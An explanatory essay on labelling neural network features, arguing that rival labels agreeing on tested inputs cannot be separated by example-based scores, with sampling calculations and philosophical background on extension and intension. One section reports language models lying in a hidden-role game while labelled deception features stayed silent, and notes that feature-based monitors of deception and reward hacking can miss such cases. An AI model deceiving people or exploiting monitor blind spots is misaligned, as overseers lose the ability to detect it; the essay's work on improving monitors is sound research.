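# When Two Explanations of a Neural Network Feature Fit the Same Examples

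## What it means to explain a feature, and how two explanations can agree

Interpretability research tries to find out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. In much of this work, researchers pick out one quantity inside the network, look at the inputs that raise it, and write a short label for what those inputs have in common, such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge" or "plural nouns". They then use the label in place of the quantity when they describe what the network computes and when they build tools to detect unwanted behaviour. But two labels with quite different meanings can fit the same inputs. If researchers check only inputs on which the two labels agree, the check gives them no reason to prefer one to the other.

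### Activations, neurons and features

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A neuron is one position in that list. In a language model, the input is split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces a list for each token based on that token and the text before it.

The obvious thing to explain is the single neuron, and early work did just that. The trouble is that most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated kinds of text. On a widely held hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second model that researchers train to find such directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them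 on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by the company Anthropic. Write $\mathbf{h}$ for the layer's list of numbers at one token. The SAE computes an activation $f_i$ for each of its units, then rebuilds $\mathbf{h}$ from those activations:

$$f_i(\mathbf{h}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{h} + b_i), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

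ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that belongs to unit $i$. Training sets all the weights by penalising both the squared error between $\mathbf{h}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ and the total size of the unit activations. The second penalty pushes most units to zero on any given token. The largest of the three SAEs had about 34 million units, yet on average fewer than 300 were active at a time. The rebuilt lists accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals, so the units may leave out a fair part of what the layer carries.

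A neuron, a direction and an SAE unit each yield a single number for every input. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) therefore allow explanations of any scalar function of the network's input. "Feature" is the general word for all of them. A feature fires, or activates, on an input when its value is above zero, or above a threshold the researcher sets.

### How a feature gets its label

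Nobody can read 34 million features by hand, so researchers use language models to explain them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version of the usual pipeline. They ran ten million tokens of web text through the network and recorded where each feature activated. For each feature, they gave a language model forty short excerpts that activated it, with the activating tokens marked, and asked for a concise description of the pattern. They then gave a language model the description and further excerpts, only some of which activated the feature, and asked it to tell them apart. The better it does, the higher the description scores. There are several scoring formulas, and they measure different things. Writing the descriptions cost about $200 per million features.

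A feature's label depends on which excerpts are used to write it. Many pipelines use only the excerpts that activate the feature most strongly. Paulo and colleagues found that this gives specific descriptions that miss many of the weaker activations, while excerpts drawn evenly from the full range of strengths can give descriptions too broad to mean much. Current practice mixes the two. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the model that writes the label receives up to ten top examples and five more from each quarter of the activation range. A different model then tests the label on excerpts from a separate set of articles: up to 50 that activate the feature, 50 inactive ones chosen at random, and up to 50 "harder" inactive ones that activate a feature with a similar direction.

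Researchers call the inputs used for the test the probing dataset. Oikarinen and colleagues insist that it should share nothing with the examples used to produce the description, since otherwise a description can score well by fitting quirks of those examples. Keeping the two sets separate addresses this error, but it doesn't rule out a second description that would have passed the same test equally well.

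### Extension and intension

According to Oikarinen and colleagues, an input-based explanation should be a human-readable approximation of the function that takes each input to the feature's activation. A short label is a crude approximation because it only divides inputs into those it applies to and those it does not. Philosophers distinguish a description's extension, the set of things it applies to, from its intension, the condition a thing must meet for the description to apply, including in cases that have never come up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* takes its stock example from Rudolf Carnap. "Human" and "featherless biped" apply to the same creatures, so they are coextensive, but there could have been a featherless biped that was not human.

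Teaching a word by pointing at an example can leave its meaning ambiguous. In *Extensions and Intensions*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines someone who points at one tiger and says "tiger", and a listener who takes the word to mean "dangerous animal" or "yellow thing". A language model that labels features has the same problem, because it receives only some of the inputs that activate a feature (part of its extension) and has to guess the property the feature represents (its intension).

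Suppose a feature fires on "Monday", "Tuesday" and "Friday" and stays at zero on "pizza", "London" and "run". One researcher labels it "days of the week", and another labels it "capitalised words ending in -day".

| Input | Feature | "Days of the week" | "Capitalised words ending in -day" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, Tuesday, Friday | fires | applies | applies |
| pizza, London, run | silent | does not apply | does not apply |
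| Faraday | not tested | does not apply | applies |
| lundi (French for Monday) | not tested | applies | does not apply |

Both labels fit the six tested words perfectly, so any score that depends only on those words must be the same for both. The labels are rival explanations because they fit the tested inputs equally well but differ in meaning. "Faraday" and "lundi" are separating inputs, on which the rivals predict different activations. If the feature fires on "lundi" but not on "Faraday", that is evidence against the spelling label, and the reverse result is evidence against the meaning label. If it fires on neither, both labels are wrong, and a narrower one such as "English names of days" becomes the natural candidate. A label that survives this test still has other rivals. For example, "working days" also fits all six original words, and only "Saturday" or "Sunday" could show that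 it is wrong.

Some features do fit a label about spelling. A participant in *DECODE* (2026) found one that fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and apparently on every such word except "state", which had its own feature. The other label is just as realistic, since *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, represent the days of the week in a circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), which also studies weekdays, uses text excerpts that end in other capitalised words as controls. These check for the effect of capitalisation but aren't aimed at the ending "-day".

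The opposite problem occurs when one label fits many features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features annotated by human experts and found the label "plural nouns" on 101 of them. This problem needs a different solution. The same label can be the correct explanation for each of a hundred features, but "days of the week" and "capitalised words ending in -day" cannot both be the correct explanation for one feature.

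### Three grades of agreement

Two explanations agree on an input $x$, written $E_1(x) = E_2(x)$, when both apply to $x$ or neither does. How much their agreement matters depends on which inputs it covers. They might agree on every input in the probing dataset, on every input that occurs in the network's training text or ordinary use, or on every possible input. Each of these conditions is stronger than the one before.

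Agreement on the tested inputs is the easiest kind to break. "Faraday" and "lundi" both appear in ordinary text, and a researcher who thinks of them can settle the matter in seconds, but nobody looks. A few dozen inactive excerpts drawn at random from web text will almost certainly contain nothing like "Faraday", so they rule out "all words" and "all nouns" but not the serious rivals. Harder negatives like those in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* are an improvement, but they are chosen by similarity between features, so an excerpt with "Faraday" would be included only if a feature with a similar direction happened to fire on it. The remedy for this kind of agreement is to test more inputs, chosen because the rival explanations disagree about them.

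When two explanations agree on every text that occurs, collecting more text cannot separate them. For example, one explanation might be "days of the week" and the other "days of the week, except after a certain string of forty random characters". If the string appears nowhere in the training data and no user ever types it, a researcher could run the whole internet through the network and find no difference. The explanations still make different claims about the network, and someone who wanted to exploit the exception could type the string. To separate them, a researcher has to suspect a particular exception and construct an input that tests it. Researchers cannot test every input, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than $10^{150}$ different texts of just 32 tokens. They therefore need some other way to decide which rival explanations deserve a test, and many people would say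 that the forty-character exception does not deserve one until something suggests it exists.

If two explanations of a feature agree on every possible input, no input, natural or constructed, can distinguish them. Sometimes the explanations differ only in wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) mentions that woodchucks are also called whistle-pigs, so "mentions of woodchucks" and "mentions of whistle-pigs" pick out the same passages in any text, and a researcher can use whichever name is more familiar. In another of its examples, every equilateral triangle is equiangular and vice versa. No drawing could therefore separate "triangles with equal sides" from "triangles with equal angles" as labels for a feature in an image network, yet the network might detect these triangles by comparing lengths or by comparing angles. The difference doesn't matter for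 predicting when the feature fires, but a researcher who wants to know how the network works needs evidence beyond the feature's response to inputs, such as what happens when they change the parts of the network that feed into it.

### What a wrong label costs

Rival explanations give the same summary of the tests already done, but they make different predictions about inputs that nobody has tested. The difference matters because people use labels to predict what a feature will do, not only to summarise past tests.

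*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) applies what amounts to the "lundi" test to real features. Karne took features of Gemma-3-27B, a Google language model, that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose published labels named a topic, such as "Olympic athletes". If the label is right, the feature should also fire on the same sentence in Serbian. At the deepest of the four layers tested, the features failed to fire on 7.3% of English rewordings and 30.1% of the Serbian versions. They missed more Serbian in Cyrillic script (34.6%) than in Latin script (25.6%), although the two versions contain the same words letter for letter. Some of the gap between languages comes from the set-up. Karne chose the features for their response to English and Russian, and read activations only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature that fired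 only earlier in the Serbian sentence counted as a miss. The difference between scripts is harder to attribute to the selection, which favoured neither. "Olympic athletes" seems to have had a rival explanation, something like "Olympic athletes, in the kinds of text the model has seen most", which could not be distinguished from it by testing in English.

Longer descriptions have the same problem. The natural language autoencoder, a newer tool, writes a short English explanation of everything a layer holds at one token. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether a reader of that explanation can pick a true account of a conversation from among fluent false ones that differ in a detail or two. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100% is a perfect ranking, a language model that judged from the explanations scored 12% for one network and about 25%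 for another. The same judge scored between 92% and 100% when it could read the conversation itself.

Getting the explanation right matters most for labels like "deception". Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a practice of finding features in worrying transcripts and then using them as probes to monitor other transcripts. Such a monitor is useful if the feature fires when the model deceives someone. But "the model is deceiving someone" and "the text is about deception" may well fit the same top-activating examples, since those examples come mostly from text that people wrote. Templeton and colleagues, who found several features related to deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, warned readers not to make too much of them, because a model can know about lies without lying.

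In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) report some evidence that a feature's label may not predict when the feature fires. They had 38 language models play a party game in which a player with a hidden role does best by lying about it, and every model lied at least once. When a Gemma model told such lies, features with automatic labels like "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" mostly did not fire. Only one, about secrecy, fired reliably. They call these findings preliminary and acknowledge that the sparse autoencoder may instead have no feature for this sort of lying. Either way, a monitor that relied on those labels would have missed most of the lies.

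Anthropic faced the same ambiguity when it monitored the training of Claude Mythos Preview, according to the model's system card. It flagged transcripts on which features for deception, reward hacking and similar concepts reached unusually high values, then used a Claude-based pipeline to discard groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. This filtering removes false alarms, but it cannot recover a transcript in which the model deceived someone while the deception feature stayed low, because that transcript was never flagged.

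## Why scores computed from examples cannot choose between rivals

Researchers who label thousands of features use scores to separate good labels from bad ones, but these scores cannot choose between rival explanations that agree on every tested input. This is true of nearly every score in use, even those that look very different, because researchers calculate almost all of them from the same two lists: the feature's activations on the tested inputs and the explanation's predictions for those inputs.

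### Two lists and a score

Some researchers show crowdworkers the images that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether a label fits them. Others count overlaps in a dataset that people have annotated by hand, or have a language model predict a feature's activations from its label and check how close the predictions come. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that these evaluations share one form, which they call NeuronEval. Take a probing dataset of $n$ inputs. The activation vector $\mathbf{a}$ lists the feature's activation on each input. The concept vector $\mathbf{c}$ lists whether the explanation applies to each input, or how probable it is that it does, when several raters or a model supply the judgement. The score is a function of the two:

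$$\text{score} = s_M(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{c})$$

Here $M$ names the metric. The evaluations of 19 studies fit this form. They differ in the metric, the inputs, the source of the concept vector, and whether one entry stands for a whole input, a token or a pixel. (Ontologies, which are machine-readable descriptions of a domain, add a third possible entry, "unknown", and need scores that allow for it.)

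Many metrics need yes-or-no entries, so researchers pick a threshold, such as the top 5% of activations, and write 1 for inputs above it and 0 for the rest. Then $\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{c}$ counts the inputs on which the feature fires and the explanation applies. With $|\mathbf{a}|$ for the number of inputs that activate the feature and $|\mathbf{c}|$ for the number the explanation applies to, the common metrics are:

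$$\text{precision} = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{c}}{|\mathbf{c}|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{c}}{|\mathbf{a}|}$$

$$\text{F1} = \frac{2\,\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{c}}{|\mathbf{a}|+|\mathbf{c}|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{c}}{|\mathbf{a}|+|\mathbf{c}|-\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{c}}$$

Precision falls when the explanation applies to inputs on which the feature doesn't fire, and recall falls when the feature fires on inputs the explanation doesn't cover. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs where the explanation applies and the feature fires, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. Since F1 equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, F1 and IoU always rank explanations in the same order. Some papers swap the names "precision" and "recall" because they treat the feature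 as a detector for the concept, rather than the explanation as a prediction about the feature.

Correlation needs no threshold and uses the size of each activation:

$$\text{correlation} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(a_i-\bar{a})(c_i-\bar{c})}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

where $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{c}$ are the means of the two lists and $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_c$ their standard deviations.

To show how the metrics behave, Oikarinen and colleagues imagine six pictures (a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that fires only on pets. Its activation vector is $[1,1,1,0,0,0]$. The first four rows of this table show the explanations they score, and the fifth shows one they did not consider.

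| Explanation | Concept vector | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | [1,0,1,0,0,0] | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | [0,1,0,0,0,0] | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | [1,1,1,0,0,0] | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | [1,1,1,1,1,1] | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| domesticated animal | [1,1,1,0,0,0] | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The label "animal" has perfect recall because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal, but it is far too broad. "Dog" and "cat" have perfect precision, although both are too narrow. Of the paper's four explanations, only "pet" has a perfect IoU.

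### Identical lists give identical scores

Oikarinen and colleagues conclude from their example that IoU can "unambiguously determine" the correct concept. That is true of their four candidates, but "domesticated animal" also gets a perfect IoU because it applies to the same three pictures as "pet" and so has the same concept vector. A picture of a cow would separate the two explanations, but the set doesn't include one.

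The argument needs no assumption about the metric. Suppose two explanations have concept vectors $\mathbf{c}_1$ and $\mathbf{c}_2$, and $\mathbf{c}_1=\mathbf{c}_2$. Then

$$s_M(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{c}_1) = s_M(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{c}_2)$$

for every $M$, because a function returns the same output whenever it receives the same input. A researcher could average ten metrics, train a neural network to combine them, or invent a metric that nobody has thought of yet, and the two explanations would still tie. Nor does it matter whether they fit the feature well. Two bad explanations with the same concept vector tie at the same low score.

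Current scores are computed from examples. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses accuracy, the share of held-out passages for which the judge correctly predicts whether the feature fires. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the chance that the judge rates a randomly chosen activating excerpt higher than a randomly chosen inactive one. Both scores depend only on the feature's activations and the judge's predictions.

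In practice, two labels that apply to exactly the same inputs may get slightly different scores, because a language model fills in the concept vector and makes mistakes. Such a difference is evidence about the language model's judgment, not about the feature. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 to build test sentences and found that most of its errors involved properties of form such as spelling, since the model has no direct access to the letters inside a token. They used a simple program instead for those cases. Without such a precaution, "capitalised words ending in -day" could score below "days of the week" on the same words.

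A score may even depend little on the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing, a test in which a judge sees excerpts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. On Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, the software that builds the test marks more tokens in inactive excerpts than in active ones (an average of 3.6 against 1.9 for GPT-2 features). Chen wrote a rule that uses neither the explanation nor the text. It is given the number of marks that inactive excerpts carry and classifies each excerpt by its count alone. Across 500 features, the rule reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on active and inactive excerpts) of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models that read the explanations.

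The judges apparently did not rely much on this shortcut. When Chen rebuilt the items without it, the score of the one original judge still available changed by only 0.001, and Chen found no evidence that published rankings of features are wrong. But the result weakens the case for reading a score of 0.8 as "mostly explained". Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence for an explanation only if it is higher than the score of every rule that ignores the explanation, and if explanations shuffled between features fail to beat those rules.

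Shuffling labels is a useful control, but it compares a label with weak alternatives. If a feature fires on weekdays, a shuffled label such as "plural nouns" will fail at once, but a rival label such as "working days" may score as well as the original. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats a description as a hypothesis and says the critical question is whether it separates the intended property from alternatives. Features can also score highly when less about them has been learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs while keeping some of the weights at or near their random starting values. The features of these SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

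### Tests of the metrics themselves

Metrics differ in how well they detect an explanation that is wrong on the tested inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues ran two tests on 18 metrics. Each test takes a neuron's correct (or best available) concept vector and makes it worse in a controlled way. In the Missing Labels test, each 1 in the vector has a 50% chance of becoming 0, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. In the Extra Labels test, randomly chosen 0s become 1s until the explanation applies to about twice as many inputs, which imitates one that is too broad. A sound metric should give the damaged vector a lower score. The researchers rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1 and counted the neurons for which the score dropped by more than 0.001.

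They ran the tests on real neurons from vision and language models and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. A metric passed if the score dropped for more than 90% of neurons in every version. Five did: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC. (Cosine similarity measures the angle between the two lists. AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold on the explanation's predictions varies.)

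In a further experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons whose function is known, mostly those in the final layer of a classifier, where training assigns each neuron a class. With each metric, they scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate explanation, then measured how consistently the correct pairings outranked the incorrect ones. A perfect result is 1, and chance is close to 0. The table gives the results on real neurons for ten of the metrics.

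| Metric | Score drops, Missing Labels | Score drops, Extra Labels | Ranking of known neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.877 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.867 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.841 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.804 |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.765 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.722 |
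| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.672 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.661 |

Most of the failures occur because features fire rarely. If an explanation perfectly matches a simulated neuron that fires on a fraction $\gamma$ of inputs, removing half of its positive labels lowers accuracy by $\gamma/2$, and doubling their number lowers it by $\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is 0.001, an explanation that misses half the activating inputs is still 99.95% accurate. In both tests, however, IoU falls from 1 to 0.5 and F1 falls from 1 to 0.67, no matter how rare the concept is. This matters a good deal for sparse autoencoders. In the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, the average unit fired on at most a few tokens in 100,000.

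Correlation ranks first, probably because a threshold discards information about how strongly the neuron fired. Cosine similarity is close behind, but Oikarinen and colleagues have reservations about it because it changes a lot when a constant is added to all of a neuron's activations. They also warn that final-layer neurons may not be typical of the hidden neurons researchers most want to explain.

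The two tests are meant as necessary but not sufficient conditions for a good metric. Both produce a wrong explanation by changing entries of the concept vector. If a rival has the same concept vector as the correct explanation, all 18 metrics give both the same score. For the pets neuron, F1 would score "animal" and "dog" lower than the correct label, but it could score "domesticated animal" lower only if someone added a cow to the examples.

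### How samples hide the inputs that matter

Adding inputs at random will eventually turn up a cow, if cows occur. Suppose that separating inputs have frequency $p$. A single random draw misses them with probability $1-p$, so $n$ independent draws all miss them with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

If one input in a thousand separates the rivals, the probability of drawing no separating input is $0.999^{50}\approx 0.951$ for 50 draws and $0.999^{3000}\approx 0.050$ for 3,000. As a rule of thumb, if a fraction $p$ of inputs separates the rivals, about $3/p$ draws give a 95% chance of at least one separating input. If that fraction is one in a million, each pair of rivals requires about three million draws.

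Fifty is a realistic number, as the test in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows. Suppose a label is tested on 50 activating and 50 random inactive excerpts, with no harder negatives. The feature fires on 0.1% of excerpts, and the label applies to those and to another 0.1% on which the feature does not fire. Over all text, the label has a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. But there is a 95% chance that none of the 50 inactive excerpts belongs to the extra 0.1%, and then the label gets a perfect score. If one does, the measured F1 is still 0.99, and a single mistake by the judge would lower a perfect score by the same amount.

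Labels that are too narrow are easier to detect. If a label covers only half of the activating inputs, the chance that 50 randomly chosen activating excerpts all fall in the covered half is less than one in $10^{15}$. A sample made up half of activating inputs and half of random ones is therefore much more likely to reveal that a label is too narrow than that it is too broad. This is why correlation, which passes both tests on a uniform sample, fails the Extra Labels test when Oikarinen and colleagues calculate it from 25 top-activating and 25 random inputs.

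They point out that a researcher can correct for this kind of sampling by weighting each input according to how common its type is. The correction removes the bias on average, but it cannot supply examples that the sample lacks. In the case above, the weighted precision would still be 1 about 95% of the time. If one of the extra excerpts appeared among the 50, it would stand for 2% of all text, and the weighted precision would drop to about 0.05. The true value is 0.5, so neither estimate is useful.

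In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe a feature that fired at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every instance of "stop" still got a high score under OpenAI's method, which depends mostly on recall. The researchers expected such errors to get worse as autoencoders grow and their features become more specific. They found precision too expensive to measure with GPT-4 as the judge, so they turned to much simpler explanations made of short token patterns, which a program can check with little compute.

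In 2023, a team at OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations for about 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. The method is now mainly of historical interest, but the audit of it by Huang and colleagues remains one of the clearest demonstrations of the sampling problem. The original score was the correlation between a neuron's real activations and those GPT-4 predicted from the explanation, over ten text excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001", so half of what the explanation covers is wrong. The error can affect the score only if at least one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If a fraction $q$ of the excerpts in the corpus contain it, the probability of that is $1-(1-q)^5$, or roughly $5q$ for small $q$. If $q$ is one in a thousand, the error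 would go undetected 99.5% of the time.

They then checked 300 real explanations, drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that the explanation covers, placed these in sentences and checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large corpus for strings that did activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the explanation covered them. The average F1 was 0.56, with a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50, while explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero. One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence, as the explanation predicted, but it did not fire on "Thursday" in another, and it fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The explanations did even worse in the paper's other experiment, which intervened on the neurons.

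Among the 300 explanations, the new F1 had a correlation of -0.1 with the original score, so a higher score among these top-scoring explanations gave no reason for more trust. The original score could still be informative across a wider range, since every explanation in the sample had scored above 0.8 and correlations within such a narrow band tend to be weak. The precision of 0.64 was measured on sentences that GPT-3.5 helped to construct, and it could be higher or lower on ordinary text. But constructing sentences this way helps to distinguish rival explanations. The researchers drew test sentences from the meaning of each explanation, so "pet" and "domesticated animal" would have produced different tests, and the second might well have included a cow.

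A more mathematical approach asks how far a sample can mislead. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the probing dataset as a random sample from some larger distribution and bound the gap between the score on the sample and the score on the whole distribution. For accuracy, with $n$ inputs and a list of $|C|$ candidate explanations, the gap is at most

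$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for all candidates at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. They also offer a way to report doubt. They resample the probing dataset many times, pick the best explanation each time, and return the set of explanations that win most often, with a guaranteed probability that the correct one is among them.

The guarantee assumes that the correct explanation beats every other candidate by some margin $\Delta>0$ on the whole distribution, and that $r$ is no larger than $\Delta/2$. When two rivals differ on one input in a thousand, their accuracies cannot differ by more than 0.001. With that margin, two candidates and 95% confidence, the formula gives almost nine million inputs. This number is much larger than necessary here because the bound ignores the rivals' agreement on all other inputs, a limitation that Yan and colleagues acknowledge. If the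 rivals agree on every input that occurs, $\Delta$ is zero, the assumption fails, and no number of inputs is enough. Resampling can even mislead in this situation, because two explanations with identical concept vectors tie in every resampled dataset. Software that breaks ties by list order will pick the same one all hundred times, which makes the label look perfectly stable.

All of these calculations depend on the sample coming from the right body of text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) showed that neurons in BERT, a widely used language model of the time, could appear to encode a single simple concept when they in fact encoded something far more complex, as could linear combinations of neurons. The paper traces the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the corpora, each of which covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences.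 A neuron that looked interpretable on one dataset could seem to do something entirely different on another. In the formula above, $p$ therefore depends on the corpus, and it may be zero in one and substantial in another. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that the illusion also arose because the BERT study used only the inputs that activated each neuron most, which amounts to measuring recall. It is therefore unclear how much of the illusion would remain under a metric that also penalises broad labels. Either way, testing on a second corpus takes little work, and it can separate rivals that no amount of further sampling from the first would.

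### One label, many features

McCann calls the converse problem, in which one label fits many features, descriptive collision. His study covered 722 expert-labelled features from two small language models. These features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. (McCann's counts for the two models, 470 and 277, do not add up to 722 even after removing the one duplicate he mentions, so the exact percentages may be inaccurate.) Identifying one of the 722 features takes $\log_2 722\approx 9.5$ bits of information, and its label provides 6.65 of them on average. The remaining 2.85 bits correspond to a choice among about seven features.

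The 101 features labelled "plural nouns" came from 18 layers, and the experts' notes show that they were not all alike. One fired in algebra, another in scientific text, and others predicted particular words such as "are". Nearly three quarters of the labels have three words or fewer, so longer labels would distinguish some of the features that now share one. Other features would still share a label, because a network may well represent plural nouns in much the same way at several layers.

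Ordinary scores cannot reveal a collision, for nearly the same reason that they cannot separate rivals. If two features fire on the same test inputs and have the same label, both lists are the same and so is the score. McCann therefore proposes a discrimination score. For a feature $f$ with explanation $E$, it takes the $k$ other features whose activations overlap most with those of $f$. For each such neighbour $g$, it draws pairs of texts: $t^+$, on which $f$ fires and $g$ does not, and $t^-$, on which $g$ fires and $f$ does not. A judge $J$ reads the explanation and rates how likely the feature is to fire on each text. The score is the share of pairs that the judge puts in the right order:

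$$S_{\text{disc}}(f,E)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{g}\Pr\big[J(t^+,E)>J(t^-,E)\big]$$

If $E$ is "plural nouns" and fits $f$ and $g$ equally well, the judge can only guess, so the score for that neighbour is about 0.5. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the method takes roughly 32 times as much computation as an ordinary score. McCann also suggests a method that takes less computation, which is to divide the ordinary score by the number of features that share the label.

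McCann has not yet run the discrimination score on real features or measured collisions among machine-written labels, though he expects more of them there. He acknowledges that the result will depend on which neighbours are chosen, and that some redundancy between features may be harmless. The method also cannot score the most complete collisions, because two features that fire on exactly the same texts leave no pairs to draw. The easier alternative has a worse flaw, since it divides the score of "plural nouns" by 101 even for a feature that the label describes perfectly.

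Discrimination scoring could still help to separate rival explanations, though largely by chance. It compares a feature with its closest neighbours, so its texts are harder than random ones and more likely to include an input on which the rivals disagree. For example, a weekday feature might be explained as "days of the week" or "capitalised words ending in -day". If its nearest neighbour fires on surnames, one of the texts may mention Faraday, which fits only the second explanation. The two will probably tie again if the neighbour fires on names of months.

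## What philosophers say about predicates that apply to the same things

Better samples and harder negatives make a test more likely to include an input on which two rival explanations differ. Until a test includes one, these methods don't settle what would make one of the explanations correct, or whether anything does. Philosophers have debated the same question about words.

Their usual example comes from *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, where Quine (1951) says that the phrases "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" perhaps apply to the same things but differ in meaning. If every animal with either organ also has the other, the set of creatures with hearts is the set of creatures with kidneys, because sets with the same members are identical. In *Intensional entities*, Bealer swaps one word to show that the concepts still differ. "Necessarily, creatures with kidneys have kidneys"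 is true, but "Necessarily, creatures with hearts have kidneys" is false, since evolution could have produced an animal with a heart and some other way to clean its blood.

Guigon (2015), in *Coextension and Identity*, defends the view that "has a heart" and "has kidneys" ascribe the same property to an animal, at least for philosophers who explain properties through the things that have them. On this view, people who count two properties have mistaken a difference in meaning for a difference in the world. The dispute has limited bearing on labels, because an animal with a heart and no kidneys would fit one phrase and not the other however many properties there are, and anyone who relies on a label needs it to be right about such cases.

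Quine asks how anyone could tell agreement that rests on meaning, as with "bachelor" and "unmarried man", from agreement that rests on an accident of biology. A swap like Bealer's seems to separate the two, since the bachelor pair passes and the heart pair fails, but it helps only someone who already understands "necessarily". That word here means something like "true by virtue of meaning", so the test relies on the notion it was supposed to explain. Quine adds that for most purposes agreement in extension is as close to sameness of meaning as we need to get.

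### Carnap's two dictionaries

Quine wanted evidence from behaviour, and Carnap (1955), in *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, set out to supply it. He imagines a linguist who knows no German and studies a single speaker, Karl. The linguist points at things and notes whether Karl is willing to call each one a "Hund" (dog). Karl accepts some, rejects others, and won't commit himself on the rest. Both sides of the debate agree that the linguist can find the extension of "Hund" this way, subject to the usual errors of empirical work.

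Carnap adds a second linguist, who agrees with the first about which things Karl would apply a certain word to (p. 37). Even if they have searched the whole world, they can still disagree about what the word means, because several properties, possibly infinitely many, have exactly that extension. According to the position Carnap calls extensionalist, the linguists may choose whichever property they like. They might prefer a simple one, but neither choice is right or wrong. He attributes this position to Quine, who had written that until someone defines synonymy there is "nothing for the lexicographer to be right or wrong about". Carnap himself holds that each dictionary entry is an empirical hypothesis about Karl.

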